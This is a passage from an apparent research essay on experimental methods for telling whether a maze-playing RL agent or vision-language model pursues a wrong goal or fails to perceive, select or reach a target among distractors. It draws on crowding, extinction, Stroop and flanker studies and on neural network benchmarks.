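The third condition requires a distractor that doesn't itself attract the agent, and the tester can't tell this by looking at it. Brown and Young found that training an agent to pursue one feature could change how much it pursued other features, an effect they call feature confusion. Agents trained on two goals in sequence also kept some of their attraction to features of the first goal, even when those features played no part in the second. An object that has nothing in common with the current goal may therefore attract the agent because of earlier training. The tester can check for this by placing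 the distractor alone in a maze and comparing how often the agent touches it with how often it touches an invisible object in the same place.

Brown and Young's data could supply many neutral-clutter tests. Their 24 test objects came in four colours and six shapes. For an agent with a single training goal, 23 of the pairs include the goal, and in 15 of them the other object shares neither its colour nor its shape. At 100 episodes per pair, that makes 1,500 episodes of the goal beside an object that probably has little appeal to the agent. If the agent often reached neither object in these pairs, it would generally have trouble when a second object is present, and its choices between other objects would be harder to interpret as preferences.

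Matching the rival's size and contrast means matching them in the network's input, which can differ from what a person sees. In their task with the cheese and the dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the network one grid of numbers marking the cheese and six identical grids marking the dish, to encourage the agent to rely on the dish. A fair distractor in this task would also need six grids, because the dish might disrupt the network's response to the cheese simply by supplying more input.

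The distractor should also have the same physical consequences as the rival. If an agent can walk through the distractor but not through the rival, the conflict condition is harder to navigate, and the tester may mistake the effect of that difficulty for attraction to the rival. For example, touching the dish ended the episode, so a dish in a narrow passage blocked the way to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accounted for this when they calculated the shortest route.

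Familiarity is the hardest thing to match. For an agent trained with one object per maze, any second object is a distribution shift, and a strange one is a larger shift. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' task with keys and chests shows that a control condition can fail for this reason. Most of their agents did well on the ability check, which used levels with three keys and ten chests. Only the agents trained solely on levels with ten keys and three chests did worse, because the check's levels were unfamiliar to them.

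If the agent performs worse because a distractor is unfamiliar, it has still lost some ability, which weakens the inference that it has a wrong goal. But this loss can also make a real preference look like incompetence. A yellow gem shares its colour with the yellow line that the agent trained on, while a purple star shares nothing with it. If the agent fails beside the purple star but would have coped beside the gem, the test with the star overstates how much clutter impairs the agent when the gem is present. One remedy is to use several distractors, some built from familiar colours and shapes and some entirely new, and report the loss of performance from clutter for each. If only the new ones cause trouble, unfamiliarity is the likely reason.

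Adding distractors to training would make them familiar, but it would also change what the agent learns. Brown and Young trained some of their agents with a distractor in the maze. Touching it gave no reward, and each step towards it reduced the reward by 0.1, so these agents had a reason to learn to pass other objects by. Such agents are worth studying, but their success in clutter is weak evidence of how an agent without this practice would do.

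### What the four explanations predict

Suppose an agent reliably reaches a lone target but often takes the rival in a conflict. If it has the wrong goal, it detects both objects and goes for the one it favours. If it fails to perceive, it no longer detects the target once other objects are present. If it fails to select, it detects both objects, but the closer or more conspicuous one controls its movements. If it fails to execute, it sets off for the target but doesn't arrive. The table gives the most likely outcome of each condition.

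| Condition | Wrong goal | Failure to perceive | Failure to select | Failure to execute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | Target | Target | Target | Target |
| Rival alone | Rival | Rival | Rival | Rival |
| Target with inert distractors | Target | Often neither, after wandering | Distractor first, or hesitation between the two | Heads for the target but often doesn't arrive |
| Target with lookalike | Target | Lookalike or neither | Often the lookalike | Heads for the target but often doesn't arrive |
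| Full conflict | Rival | Rival | The closer or more conspicuous object | Often neither; rival by accident |
| Distances varied | Rival, until the detour is too long | Rival, wherever the target is | Mostly the closer object | More failures on longer routes |
| Conflict that continues | Rival, then target | Rival, then target | First object, then the other | Target only if the rival was the obstacle |

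All four explanations predict the same results when the target or the rival appears alone, so tests with single objects can't distinguish them. In the full conflict, a wrong goal and a failure to perceive both send the agent to the rival. Varying the distances may not separate these two either, since an agent with a very strong preference will also take the rival wherever the target is. When the episode continues, even a failure to select can produce the same sequence as a wrong goal. Inert distractors are the first condition that clearly separates a wrong goal from the other explanations, because only an agent with a wrong goal should still reach the target reliably.

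This series of conditions can't detect one version of the failure to perceive. Suppose that yellow objects, and only yellow objects, suppress the network's response to red ones. The agent would reach the red line beside an inert distractor or a grey gem but miss it beside a yellow gem, matching the wrong-goal column in every row. To exclude this, the tester needs evidence that the network still registers the target while the rival is present.

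Real failures may also be mixed or change partway through. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) similarly divides the failures of language models on long tasks. A model may form the wrong goal, miss information it needs, lose a correctly represented goal when an obstacle or complicated subtask displaces it, or skip checking its work. The first two correspond roughly to a wrong goal and a failure to perceive. The third has no column in the table, but it could occur in a maze if an agent started towards the target and then turned away. A tester who records only the first object touched would miss this, so it is worth saving the whole path.

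### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Two agents each play 200 episodes in each of three conditions. In the neutral-clutter condition, an inert distractor stands where the rival would be. Touching the rival ends the episode, but the agent can walk over the distractor without ending it.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Target-alone: reaches target | 96% | 96% |
| Neutral-clutter: reaches target | 90% | 52% |
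| Conflict: reaches target | 30% | 34% |
| Conflict: takes rival | 66% | 20% |
| Conflict: reaches neither | 4% | 46% |
| **Clutter cost (95% interval)** | **6 points (1 to 11)** | **44 points (37 to 51)** |
| **Rival cost (95% interval)** | **60 points (52 to 68)** | **18 points (8 to 28)** |

Each cost is a difference between two success rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$. If each rate comes from $n$ independent episodes, the standard error of the difference is

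$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of Agent A's performance drop from clutter is $\sqrt{0.96 \times 0.04/200 + 0.90 \times 0.10/200} \approx 0.025$. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5 points, to each side of the estimate.

Between the target-alone condition and the conflict, Agent A's success falls by 66 points and Agent B's by 62. But A's success barely changes when a harmless object is added and drops sharply when the object is a rival, which A takes in two episodes out of three. A rarely finishes with neither object, so it still navigates the maze competently. This is the pattern to expect if A is pursuing the wrong goal.

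Agent B's success rate drops 44 points before any rival appears. In the conflict, it reaches neither object in 46% of episodes, close to the 48% in which it misses the target in neutral clutter. Most of its failures can therefore be explained without the rival.

Agent B's success still fell by 18 points, from 52% in neutral clutter to 34% in the conflict, and this drop is clearly above zero. Accidental contact may explain part of it. Suppose that A and B bump into whatever stands in the rival's place 20% of the time, the rate for an invisible object in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small maze. This does no harm in neutral clutter, but it ends the episode in the conflict. If accidents are as likely in episodes that would have succeeded as in the others, B's expected success in the conflict is 0.8 × 52%, or about 42%, even if the rival doesn't attract it at all. The remaining gap is about 8 points,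 with an interval from −1 to 16, so it could be zero. B also took the rival in 20% of episodes, the same rate that accidents alone would produce.

The same correction barely affects Agent A. Without any attraction to the rival, its expected success rate is 0.8 × 90%, or 72%, but it scored 30%, a gap of 42 points (35 to 49). It also took the rival more than three times as often as accidents would explain. Only A's results are evidence of a wrong goal, though interference specific to the rival could also explain them. B might have a weak preference for the rival too, but its trouble with clutter is large enough to hide one. A tester could avoid the need for this correction by making the distractor end the episode as well.

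### Ceilings and differences between seeds

Both invented agents score 96% with a lone target, but one might go straight to it while the other wanders for most of the episode. The one that wanders finishes closer to the time limit, so its score will probably drop more when clutter is added. A shorter time limit or a smaller target would reveal this difference. Testers who report times should give the full distribution, because an average can mislead. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that an agent could solve most levels in about 4 steps and get stuck in the rest, giving a median of 4 and a mean of 200, though they rarely saw this in practice.

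The highest possible score may also be below 100%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues randomly placed walls on about a quarter of the squares, so some mazes had no path to the cheese. They took the score of agents trained entirely on levels with displaced cheese as the realistic maximum for those levels. When conditions use different mazes, a difference in the number of unsolvable mazes can look like an effect of clutter. Using the same mazes in every condition avoids this and often makes the estimates more precise. If Agent A's 6-point drop in clutter came from 14 mazes that it solved only with the target alone and 2 that it solved only in clutter, the interval would narrow from 1–11 points to 2–10.

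Subtraction has a ceiling of its own, because an agent can't lose more to the rival than it had left after clutter. Agent B could lose at most 52 points and Agent A could lose 90. It therefore helps to report a ratio as well. Burden and colleagues multiply an agent's chances of seeing a reward and of navigating to it, since skill at one can't make up for lack of the other. On the same reasoning,

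$$P(\text{reach target}) = P(\text{perceive}) \times P(\text{select} \mid \text{perceive}) \times P(\text{execute} \mid \text{perceive and select}).$$

If the rival changes only the middle factor, dividing the success rate in the conflict by the rate in neutral clutter gives the share of that factor that remains. This share is 33% for A and 65% for B, or about 42% and 82% after allowing for accidents. Both the ratios and the subtraction suggest that the rival affects A more, but the ratios suggest a somewhat larger effect on B than the 18 points from subtraction do. When the two measures rank two agents differently, neither should be used to decide which agent the rival affects more.

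All the intervals so far describe one trained agent and leave out the differences between random seeds, which were large in the maze experiment. Past a certain point, running more episodes with the same agents hardly reduces the uncertainty these differences create. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the true drop in performance from adding a rival object varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 25 points. Ten agents with 200 episodes per condition would give an average drop with a standard error of about 8 points. Twenty agents with only 20 episodes per condition would give a standard error of about 6 points, with a fifth as many episodes in total.

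An average can also fail to describe any individual agent. If half the seeds produce a rival cost of 0 and half produce 80, the mean is 40, a value no agent has. Studying agents individually requires many episodes for each. In the study of newborn chicks, the experimenters collected more than 700 test trials per chick, which let them check whether the overall result held for each bird.

### Brief retraining

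Shah and colleagues define a system as capable of a task if it can be quickly tuned to do it, which suggests one more test. Researchers could reward a maze agent for reaching the target in the condition where it failed, then compare the number of episodes it needs with the number a new network needs to learn the same task. For a language model, Shah and colleagues also count a change of prompt as tuning.

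The test is most useful when the other conditions leave doubt about ability. If Agent B learned to reach the target in neutral clutter almost at once, it probably already had most of the ability it needed, and its 44-point loss would reflect a small gap. Retraining in the conflict condition is harder to interpret, because rewarding the agent for passing over the rival can change its goal as well as its skill. A quick recovery there suggests that the agent could easily learn to get the target, but it can't show what the agent was pursuing before retraining.

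The retraining may create the ability it is supposed to reveal. An agent that never learned to detect red lines can still navigate a maze, recognise walls and head for things it does detect. It only has to learn to detect red lines, so it will easily beat a new network and pass the test. The comparison with learning from scratch therefore measures everything the agent knows, most of which isn't in question.

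A stricter comparison would use an agent that has all the other skills but certainly lacks the one being tested. To test whether an agent can detect red lines, one could train a second agent on yellow lines in the same way but with the red grid of its input blanked out, then restore the grid and retrain both. In an invented example, the agent under test needs 2,000 episodes, the second agent needs 2,500 and a new network needs 100,000. The agent under test looks very capable compared with the new network, but it needs only 500 fewer episodes than the second agent, which is slight evidence that it could detect red lines before retraining.

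A tester can also retrain the agent with one set of distractors and test it with another. If the agent improves only with the distractors it practised on, the retraining probably taught it to ignore those objects. Wider improvement is more consistent with an ability the agent already had, but it isn't proof, since an agent can also learn a general rule quickly. Testers should fix the number of retraining episodes in advance, because almost any agent would pass with enough of them.

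## Checking that the target is still perceived among other objects

None of the conditions so far shows directly that a network still registers the target while the rival is present. Even people with good eyesight can miss an object among other objects when they would recognise it on its own, and psychologists have measured when this happens.

### Crowding

Crowding is the failure to recognise an object because other objects are close to it. It mostly affects side vision. Someone looking straight ahead may easily read a single letter off to the right. If another letter appears on each side of it, they can still tell that something is there but can't say which letter it is. The neighbours don't cover the letter, and enlarging all three without moving them apart doesn't help.

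In 1970 Herman Bouma proposed that neighbouring letters interfere with recognising a letter if they are closer to it than half its distance from the point of gaze. On a screen 60 cm away, a letter 10 degrees to the side is about 10.5 cm from where the person is looking, so by this rule any letter within 5 degrees of it, or roughly 5 cm, will interfere. Bouma later reduced the factor from 0.5 to 0.4. The rule has held up well for many kinds of pattern and over at least a hundredfold range, according to *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision*.

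Kurzawski, Burchell and colleagues (2023), in *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers*, flashed three letters for 150 milliseconds and asked people to name the middle one. They looked for the spacing $s$ at which people were right 70% of the time, and fitted

$$s = b(\varphi + \varphi_0),$$

where $\varphi$ is the distance from the point of gaze in degrees and $\varphi_0$ is a small constant. This formula explained 82% of the variation in 650 measurements. The slope $b$ was 0.23, which puts the critical distance in the example at about 2.5 cm instead of 5. Part of the disagreement with Bouma comes from method, such as how many letters people choose from and what success rate counts as the threshold. Direction matters too. *Human V4 size predicts crowding distance* gives the critical distance along a line from the point of gaze as typically twice the distance at right angles to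 it.

When Kurzawski and colleagues did not track eye movements, the average slope for letters 5 degrees to the left or right was 0.12. It was 0.20 when they showed letters only to people who were looking at the central cross. They think people in the untracked test sometimes looked towards where they expected the letter. An agent that can turn its camera or walk closer can also get a better view, so a test with a fixed view may show interference that the agent would overcome by moving.

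How sharply people saw a single letter at the centre of gaze also didn't predict how much crowding they had in side vision. This is only limited evidence against relying on single-object tests, because the two measurements came from different parts of the visual field.

### Extinction

Some people with damage to one side of the brain, usually the right, have a condition called extinction. When a clinician wiggles a finger to the patient's left or right, the patient reports it correctly. When the clinician wiggles a finger on both sides at once, a patient with right-sided damage reports only the one on the right. The review *Visuospatial Neglect* cites a finding by Becker and Karnath that 24% of patients with right-hemisphere damage have extinction. Single stimuli can't reveal it, so clinicians also test with two at once.

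*Virtual reality tasks with eye tracking for mild spatial neglect assessment* describes a small pilot study of stroke patients. Five of them had spatial neglect, a related disorder in which patients may miss things on one side even when nothing is on the other. The median patient with neglect found all 16 targets that appeared alone on the left but missed 4 of 16 left-hand targets when another appeared on the right. Ten healthy people had a median of no misses. Three of the five patients missed between 4 and 13 left-hand targets in these double trials, and the other two missed none.

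A person who misses single targets on the left would also miss some there when targets appear on both sides. The bedside test in *The Prognosis of Allocentric and Egocentric Neglect* corrects for this. It has 4 trials on the left, 4 on the right and 8 on both sides. Suppose a patient reports all 4 single fingers on the right and 3 on the left, a gap of 1. There are twice as many trials with fingers on both sides, so the expected gap there is 2. If the patient reports 8 fingers on the right and only 2 on the left in those trials, the gap is 6, and the second finger accounts for the 4 extra misses. The same correction works for a maze agent with blind spots, provided that the target stands in the same places in both conditions.

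Short tests can fail to detect extinction because patients often miss the left-hand stimulus on only some trials. *Visual neglect in posterior cortical atrophy*, a paper on a degenerative brain disease, diagnoses extinction when a patient misses at least 16% of stimuli on one side in double trials. A patient who misses exactly 16% has about a one-in-four chance of missing none in 8 double trials ($0.84^8 \approx 0.25$). With 40 trials, the chance is about one in a thousand.

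A maze agent with the same deficit as these patients would appear to prefer objects on the right, though no clinician would conclude that the patients prefer fingers on that side.

### Visual search

In crowding and extinction, one or two neighbours are enough to hide an object. In visual search, people look for a target that could be anywhere among many items, and the difficulty depends on how the target differs from the rest. A red T among black Ts seems to pop out, and finding it takes about as long among thirty letters as among four. A red T among red Ls and black Ts takes longer to find as letters are added, because neither colour nor shape alone identifies it. Psychologists call this a conjunction search.

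Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, analysed a public set of 75,910 human trials. In conjunction searches, each extra item added 9.2 milliseconds to response times when the target was present and 25.7 when it was absent. People answered correctly about 98% of the time throughout, so extra items slowed them down but hardly affected their accuracy.

An agent that processes each image once and then has to move can't take longer within a step to be more accurate. Difficulty in picking out the target will therefore tend to cause errors, unless the agent gets another look before it commits to a move. A tester comparing people with such an agent should limit how long the people can look.

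### Why objects compete

The leading account of these effects is biased competition, which Robert Desimone and John Duncan set out in 1995. Objects in view compete for the brain's limited capacity to process them, and a stronger response to one weakens the response to others. An object has an advantage if it is conspicuous, for instance because of its high contrast, or if it matches what the person is looking for. In this account, damage to the right side of the brain puts objects on the left at a disadvantage, which matters only when they compete with something on the right. Competition may not explain crowding, for which many researchers favour pooling, the idea that the visual system blends the features of nearby objects.

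A simplified version shows why a lone object is such a weak test. Give each object a competitive weight $w$ and suppose that the target's share of processing is

$$\text{share}_{\text{target}} = \frac{w_{\text{target}}}{w_{\text{target}} + \sum w_{\text{others}}}.$$

A target presented alone has a share of 100%, however small its weight. If its weight is 0.2, its share drops to about 17% beside a rival with a weight of 1, but only to 50% beside a distractor with a weight of 0.2. The target can therefore be perceptible beside a dull distractor but not beside the rival, which is another reason to match the distractor and the rival in contrast.

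Biased competition also makes it harder to tell a failure to perceive from a wrong goal. If looking for something strengthens the response to it, an agent that has learned to pursue yellow gems may register red lines less well because of that goal. Evidence that the agent doesn't perceive the red line then wouldn't rule out a wrong goal. We would also need to test whether it can register the line when directed to look for lines.

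### Crowding in neural networks

Volokitin, Roig and Poggio tested whether artificial networks have the same trouble in *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?* (2017). They trained small image-recognition networks on handwritten even digits, each alone in an image, then added one or two other characters. Recognition got worse with more neighbours and with closer ones. Odd digits interfered slightly more than characters from other alphabets, as expected if similarity matters. But printed letters interfered most, although they look less like handwritten digits. The researchers attribute this to the letters' many edges and bright pixels, which strongly activate the network's filters. About 40% of the pixels in a letter image were white, compared with about 20% for the handwritten characters.

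Training with neighbours present helped only in the arrangement used in training. Networks trained with a neighbour 120 pixels away on each side recognised digits better with those neighbours than alone. When the neighbours were 240 pixels away, accuracy fell below the level for lone digits. Clutter can thus improve the performance of an agent trained in clutter when the arrangement is familiar and reduce it in other arrangements, so a single neutral-clutter test may make clutter seem more or less harmful than it generally is.

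Some of this crowding may come from shrinking the images. They were 1,920 pixels wide with digits of 120 pixels, but the standard network received them at 60 pixels wide, which left less than 4 pixels for each digit and made neighbouring digits touch. A second kind of network also received sharper close-ups of the centre of the image, and one version of it could recognise a digit even against a photograph of a real place, as long as the digit was near the centre.

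Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, tested object detectors, networks that draw a labelled box around each thing they find in a photograph. The researchers pasted an elephant into a picture of a living room and moved it around. In some positions a leading detector missed the elephant, and in one it labelled the elephant a chair. Adding the elephant also made the detector miss a cup and some books and label a chair a couch, even where the elephant didn't overlap them.

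They then moved pasted objects across 29 images and checked whether the detector still found the original contents. By a fairly loose standard, which required the new boxes to overlap the old ones by at least 50% on average, the pasted object disturbed detection in 20.6% of positions. Among positions where it overlapped no other object, the figure was 4.5%. Most of the disturbance therefore came from objects covering one another, but the pasted object sometimes affected detection of objects it didn't touch. Unnatural cut-out edges may have contributed. Odd combinations such as elephants and sofas don't fully explain the errors, because copying an object within its own photograph caused similar ones.

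The later study *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used an image generator to blend objects into street scenes. Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever a text prompt describes, still overlooked some of them. Its misses depended more on an object's location than on what the object was, and they clustered in particular places even when all the inserted objects were robots.

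### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, asked three of these models which quarter of an image contained a target, among up to 99 distractors. When the target was a digit of a different colour from the others, GPT-4o found it 85% of the time, however many distractors there were. When it had to find a 2 among 5s of the same colour, or the reverse, its accuracy fell as the number of distractors grew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the odd-coloured digit less often (68%), and Llama 3.2 90B was poor at most versions of the task.

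Burden and colleagues also retrained GPT-4o on the same-colour task. Ten examples helped a little and a hundred helped a lot, including on images with more distractors than any in the training set. The failures of Volokitin and colleagues' networks were harder to fix, but those networks were far smaller, had much less prior training, and had to handle a change in spacing rather than in the number of items. Still, GPT-4o's quick improvement suggests that it already had most of what it needed to find the digit in clutter, and it would probably count as capable by Shah and colleagues' definition.

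By mid-2026 the best models had largely overcome this difficulty in simple displays. Wick asked six model configurations whether an image contained a red T. All of them were perfect when the other letters were black Ts. With 32 letters, including red Ls, GPT-4o scored 50% and o4-mini 54%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 98%. Each display size had 25 images with the target and 25 without, so 98% means one error in 50, with a 95% interval from about 89% to almost 100%. Models almost never reported a target that wasn't there, so GPT-4o must have missed nearly every target to score 50%.

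GPT-5.5 kept its accuracy up by writing more reasoning for larger displays. To confirm that no black T was present among black Ls, it wrote about 80 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning for 4 letters and 422 for 32. People similarly take longer over larger displays. The model might make more errors if it had to act immediately, so perception tests should allow as much reasoning as the model gets when it acts.

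When all the bars in an image were vertical and Wick asked whether there was a tilted one, Claude Opus 4.8 was right only 51 times in 100. When all the bars were tilted and Wick asked about a vertical one, it was right 96 times. GPT-5.5 made no errors in either case. Evidently, even a very capable model can be accurate with one kind of clutter but not with another.

#### Reporting the target when it isn't there

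In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) gave 1,250 people and three lightweight Google models the same images of 4 to 256 items and asked whether a plain yellow square or cube was present. The models made errors on fewer than 5% of images when the target had a unique colour, but on up to 40–50% in the hardest conjunction searches. Displays that were harder for people were generally harder for the models too, with a correlation of 0.82 between human and model error rates across 18 types of display.

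In one exception, where the distractors were yellow circles and blue squares, mixing in blue circles made the search easier for people and harder for the models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people ignored everything blue and checked only the yellow items, which were now fewer. The number of objects is therefore an incomplete measure of clutter, because its effect depends on whether the viewer can ignore some of them.

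The kind of error also varied. In the search among yellow circles and blue squares, the models missed the target at most 9% of the time, but with 256 items they also reported it in more than half of the images that didn't contain it. In the hardest 3D search, they missed up to 79% of targets but hardly ever reported one that wasn't there. A tester who used only images with a target would give the models over 90% in the first search, although much of that score would come from a bias toward answering yes. Subtracting the rate of false reports from the rate of correct ones gives zero for a model that always gives the same answer. By this measure, the models score less than 50 points in the first search and about 21 in the second.

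*Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) also scores the two kinds of image separately, because simpler models often answer by default that the target is absent. Neither study is evidence about the strongest current models. Zhang and colleagues chose small models that answered without reasoning first, and both studies used artificial scenes.

### A procedure for testing an agent

An agent may reach a lone red line but go to a yellow gem when both are present. Before testing whether the agent still perceives the line, the tester should save the exact input the network receives, after any cropping, shrinking or conversion to grey. The scene on the tester's monitor is a poor guide because objects can vanish when the game shrinks the image, as they did in the original maze experiment. Rendering each scene with and without the line and subtracting one image from the other shows how many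 pixels the line changes. If it changes none, no further test of that scene is worthwhile.

Models that convert images into a limited number of tokens may lose information even when the pixels are intact. *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026) relates text recognition to how densely the text is packed and how much information each token carries. Wider line spacing lowered the character size at which recognition changed sharply. The tester should therefore check the model's image settings and not assume that a picture legible to a person is legible to the model.

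#### Separating identification from action

The next step is to find out whether the agent can identify the target when it doesn't have to go to it. A vision-language model can show this by answering a question about the image. Half the images should lack the target, and the others should include the rival in the same positions as in the conflict condition. The wording of the question should also vary, because in *BYO-Eval* (2025), which generates images for testing such models, performance dropped when the prompt was less explicit, even in scenes with widely spaced objects.

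Asking "Is there a red line?" prompts the model to look for red lines, so it may notice one it would have missed while acting. A more neutral request, such as to list the objects in the scene, gives less help. If the model finds the line only when asked about it directly, it can perceive the line but may not be using that ability when it acts. Ideally, the tester asks the question after the model has chosen its action, with the same image and instructions, and checks that adding the question doesn't change the choice.

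A maze agent that can't answer questions has to be tested indirectly. One can keep the gem and the agent in place and compare the probabilities the network gives to each move in three versions of the scene: with the red line, with an object of the same size and contrast in its place, and with nothing there. A difference between the line and the empty square shows only that the network detects something. A difference between the line and the substitute shows that it can tell the line from another object, which is the ability that fails in crowding. One should use several substitutes, because a single one might differ from the line in some irrelevant way.

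If the move probabilities don't change, the agent may not perceive the line, or it may recognise the line but have no interest in it. Reading the network's internal activations might help distinguish these cases. Researchers could also train a copy of the agent to signal whether a line is present, though the training may create an ability that the original agent lacks.

#### Varying the spacing and the number of objects

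The tester should vary spacing and number separately, since adding objects to a small maze also pushes them closer together. A reasonable design keeps the target in place and puts one neighbour 1, 2, 4 or 8 squares away, then uses two, four and eight neighbours at fixed distances where there is room. The rival should be one of the neighbours. The ranges of spacing and number should extend past those in the conflict condition, to show whether the agent is close to the point where its perception fails.

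For each arrangement, the score is the rate of correct reports minus the rate of false ones. If misses and false reports each occur about 5% of the time, 400 images with the target and 400 without it in each condition are enough to measure the difference in score between two conditions to within about 4 points. The table shows how to interpret the result when identification is good with the target alone.

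| Neutral clutter | With the rival | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Perception is intact, and the failure lies in selection, execution or the goal |
| Poor | Poor | Other objects in general interfere with perception |
| Good | Poor | This rival interferes, either because it is conspicuous or because the agent is looking for it |
| Poor | Good | The distractors are a harder test than the rival, perhaps because they are unfamiliar or too similar to the target |

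Perception counts as intact if the score with the rival present is about as high as with the target alone, at every spacing and number of objects used in the conflict condition. The tester should decide beforehand how large a drop is acceptable, for example 5 points, and require the whole confidence interval for the drop to lie within that limit.

Imperfect identification can still be informative. Suppose an agent correctly reports the red line in 92% of conflict scenes that contain it, with almost no false reports, but reaches the line in only 30% of those scenes. It fails to reach the line in 70% of them and fails to identify it in at most about 8%, so in at least about 62% it could identify the line but didn't reach it. This calculation assumes that the agent perceives as well when acting as when answering, so the two tests should use the same images and allow the same amount of reasoning.

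## Telling response competition from a preference

An agent may correctly report a red line and still go to the yellow gem beside it. It didn't overlook the line, but its choice could be a mistake rather than a preference for the gem. People also give wrong answers when they can see the right one and are trying to give it. Psychologists attribute many of these errors to response competition, in which two things in view prompt different responses and the wrong response delays or replaces the right one.

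### Words in the wrong ink

Stroop (1935), in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, asked 100 students to name colours aloud as fast as they could. They took 63.3 seconds per 100 colours when naming plain coloured squares, and 110.3 seconds, or 74% longer, when naming the ink colours of conflicting words, such as "red" in blue ink. They were supposed to correct their mistakes. With the conflicting words, 59% of the students left some mistakes uncorrected, but those students averaged only 2.6 per 200 answers, so fewer than 1% of all answers stayed wrong.

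When another 70 students read the words and ignored the ink, conflicting ink added only 2.3 seconds per 100 words, which Stroop did not consider a reliable difference. Words interfere with naming ink much more than ink interferes with reading because people have far more practice at reading. Stroop then had 32 students practise naming the ink for eight days. Their naming times fell by about a third, and the ink now interfered with their reading, which slowed from 19.4 to 34.8 seconds per 50 words.

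Practice therefore changed which response intruded, although the students were trying to follow the instructions throughout. Their corrections are good evidence that they were trying, because a student who simply preferred reading would have had no reason to go back and name the ink. In a maze that ends when the agent touches an object, the agent can't correct itself, so every slip counts as a final choice.

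### Conflicting letters

A maze with a target and a rival is more like the flanker task than the Stroop task, because the competing items are separate objects rather than the word and ink of a single object. In *Effects of noise letters upon the identification of a target letter*, Eriksen and Eriksen (1974) showed people a target letter in a known position with other letters beside it. People pressed a lever to one side for H or K and to the other for S or C, so if the target was an H, a K beside it called for the same response and an S called for the opposite one. Neighbours calling for the opposite response slowed people significantly more than neighbours calling for the same response, and people answered faster when the letters were further apart.

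Both kinds of neighbour add clutter, so the difference in performance between them measures competition between responses, much as the rival cost does in a maze with a well-matched distractor.

Neighbouring items that conflict with the target cause errors mainly when people answer quickly. Stins, Polderman and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional accuracy in response interference tasks*, sorted responses by speed and found that conflict reduced accuracy only in those faster than 600 milliseconds. In responses faster than 400 milliseconds, people did worse than chance. Those trials alone might suggest that people were trying to report the neighbours.

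The size of the effect varies between experiments. In *Investigating the Link Between Linguistic and Non-Linguistic Cognitive Control in Bilinguals*, conflicting neighbours cut accuracy from 99% to 82%, and people took 466 milliseconds on average to answer conflicting trials. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, accuracy fell only from 98% to 96%, and the average time was 531 milliseconds. The slower group made fewer errors, as expected from Stins and colleagues' result, though the two experiments may differ in other ways too.

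*Joint modeling of choices and reaction times* reproduces the pattern with simulated agents that start each trial with a prior favoring certain responses and combine it with evidence from the trial. Their fast choices mostly follow the prior, while their slow ones mostly follow the prior and evidence combined. Errors that disappear when an agent has more time are thus evidence that it was acting on its prior before it had taken the trial's evidence into account.

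#### What flanker errors don't reveal

Not all of the interference comes from competing responses. *A Hierarchical Model of Inhibitory Control* separates conflict between stimuli, such as a colour word printed in ink of a different colour, from conflict between the responses they call for. Conflict between stimuli accounted for 152 milliseconds of a 181-millisecond Stroop delay, and conflict between responses for the other 29. Much of the difficulty in the Stroop task, the textbook example, may therefore arise before two responses compete. In the flanker task, conflict between stimuli accounted for 16 milliseconds and conflict between responses for 99.

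Statistics that separate perception from bias can also mislead here. In *Endogenous and exogenous control of visuospatial selective attention in freely behaving mice*, conflicting neighbours made 16 mice less accurate, reducing their measured sensitivity to the target without adding bias towards either answer. Poorer perception could explain this, but so could mice seeing the target clearly and sometimes following the neighbour. A conflicting neighbour always points to the wrong answer, whichever that is, so following it lowers measured sensitivity without favouring one answer overall. The lack of added bias shows only that the conflict didn't make the mice favour one answer regardless of the display.

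A tester also cannot assume that an agent's interference with one pair of objects predicts its interference with another. *Bilingual advantages in executive functioning* describes an experiment in which 265 people did one flanker task with arrows and another with letters. Both tasks showed clear interference, but the two effects barely correlated across people (r = 0.03). Noisy measurement lowers such correlations, but it may not fully explain this result, since the flanker effect in *Implicit and Explicit Number-Space Associations Differentially Relate to Interference Control* had a reliability of 0.63. Testers should measure interference with the objects they want to draw conclusions about.

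### Objects that used to pay

Brian Anderson, Patryk Laurent and Steven Yantis showed in 2011 that an object can distract people because its colour once earned them money. People first received small payments for finding circles of certain colours. They then searched for an odd shape, when colour was irrelevant and no longer earned them anything. They were slower when one of the other shapes had a formerly rewarded colour, even though that shape wasn't especially conspicuous. This effect is known as value-driven capture.

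The attraction came from past reward and persisted after the task had changed. Brown and Young's maze agents similarly kept some attraction to features of an earlier goal. An agent can therefore veer towards a formerly rewarded object even if obtaining it is no longer its goal.

Capture can explain only some wrong choices, though. In people, it typically delays the search by a fraction of a second, and they still find the target. It could explain why an agent sets off in the wrong direction, or why it errs when it has to commit at once. It is a poor explanation for an agent that has twenty steps to turn back and still takes the rival object nearly every time.

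### Knowing a rule without acting on it

In 1996, John Duncan and colleagues described a different kind of failure, which they called goal neglect. People watched characters flash by in two columns and read out the letters from one side. Occasionally a plus sign appeared, which meant they should read from the right, or a minus sign, which meant the left. Some people carried on as if the sign hadn't appeared, but could explain afterwards what it meant. Duncan and colleagues later found that neglect was more common when the full set of instructions was more complex, even when the trial itself was no harder.

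An agent that recites its instructions shows that it holds the rule somewhere, but not that the rule controls what it does. One could object that a goal is whatever controls behaviour, so a person who ignores a sign doesn't have the goal of obeying it at that moment. This is partly a dispute over the word "goal", but a tester can still look for a preference by removing rules that don't apply to the current task. If the agent then goes for the target, the overall load of instructions probably caused it to choose the rival before, and a stable preference for the rival becomes less likely.

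### Robots that follow written instructions

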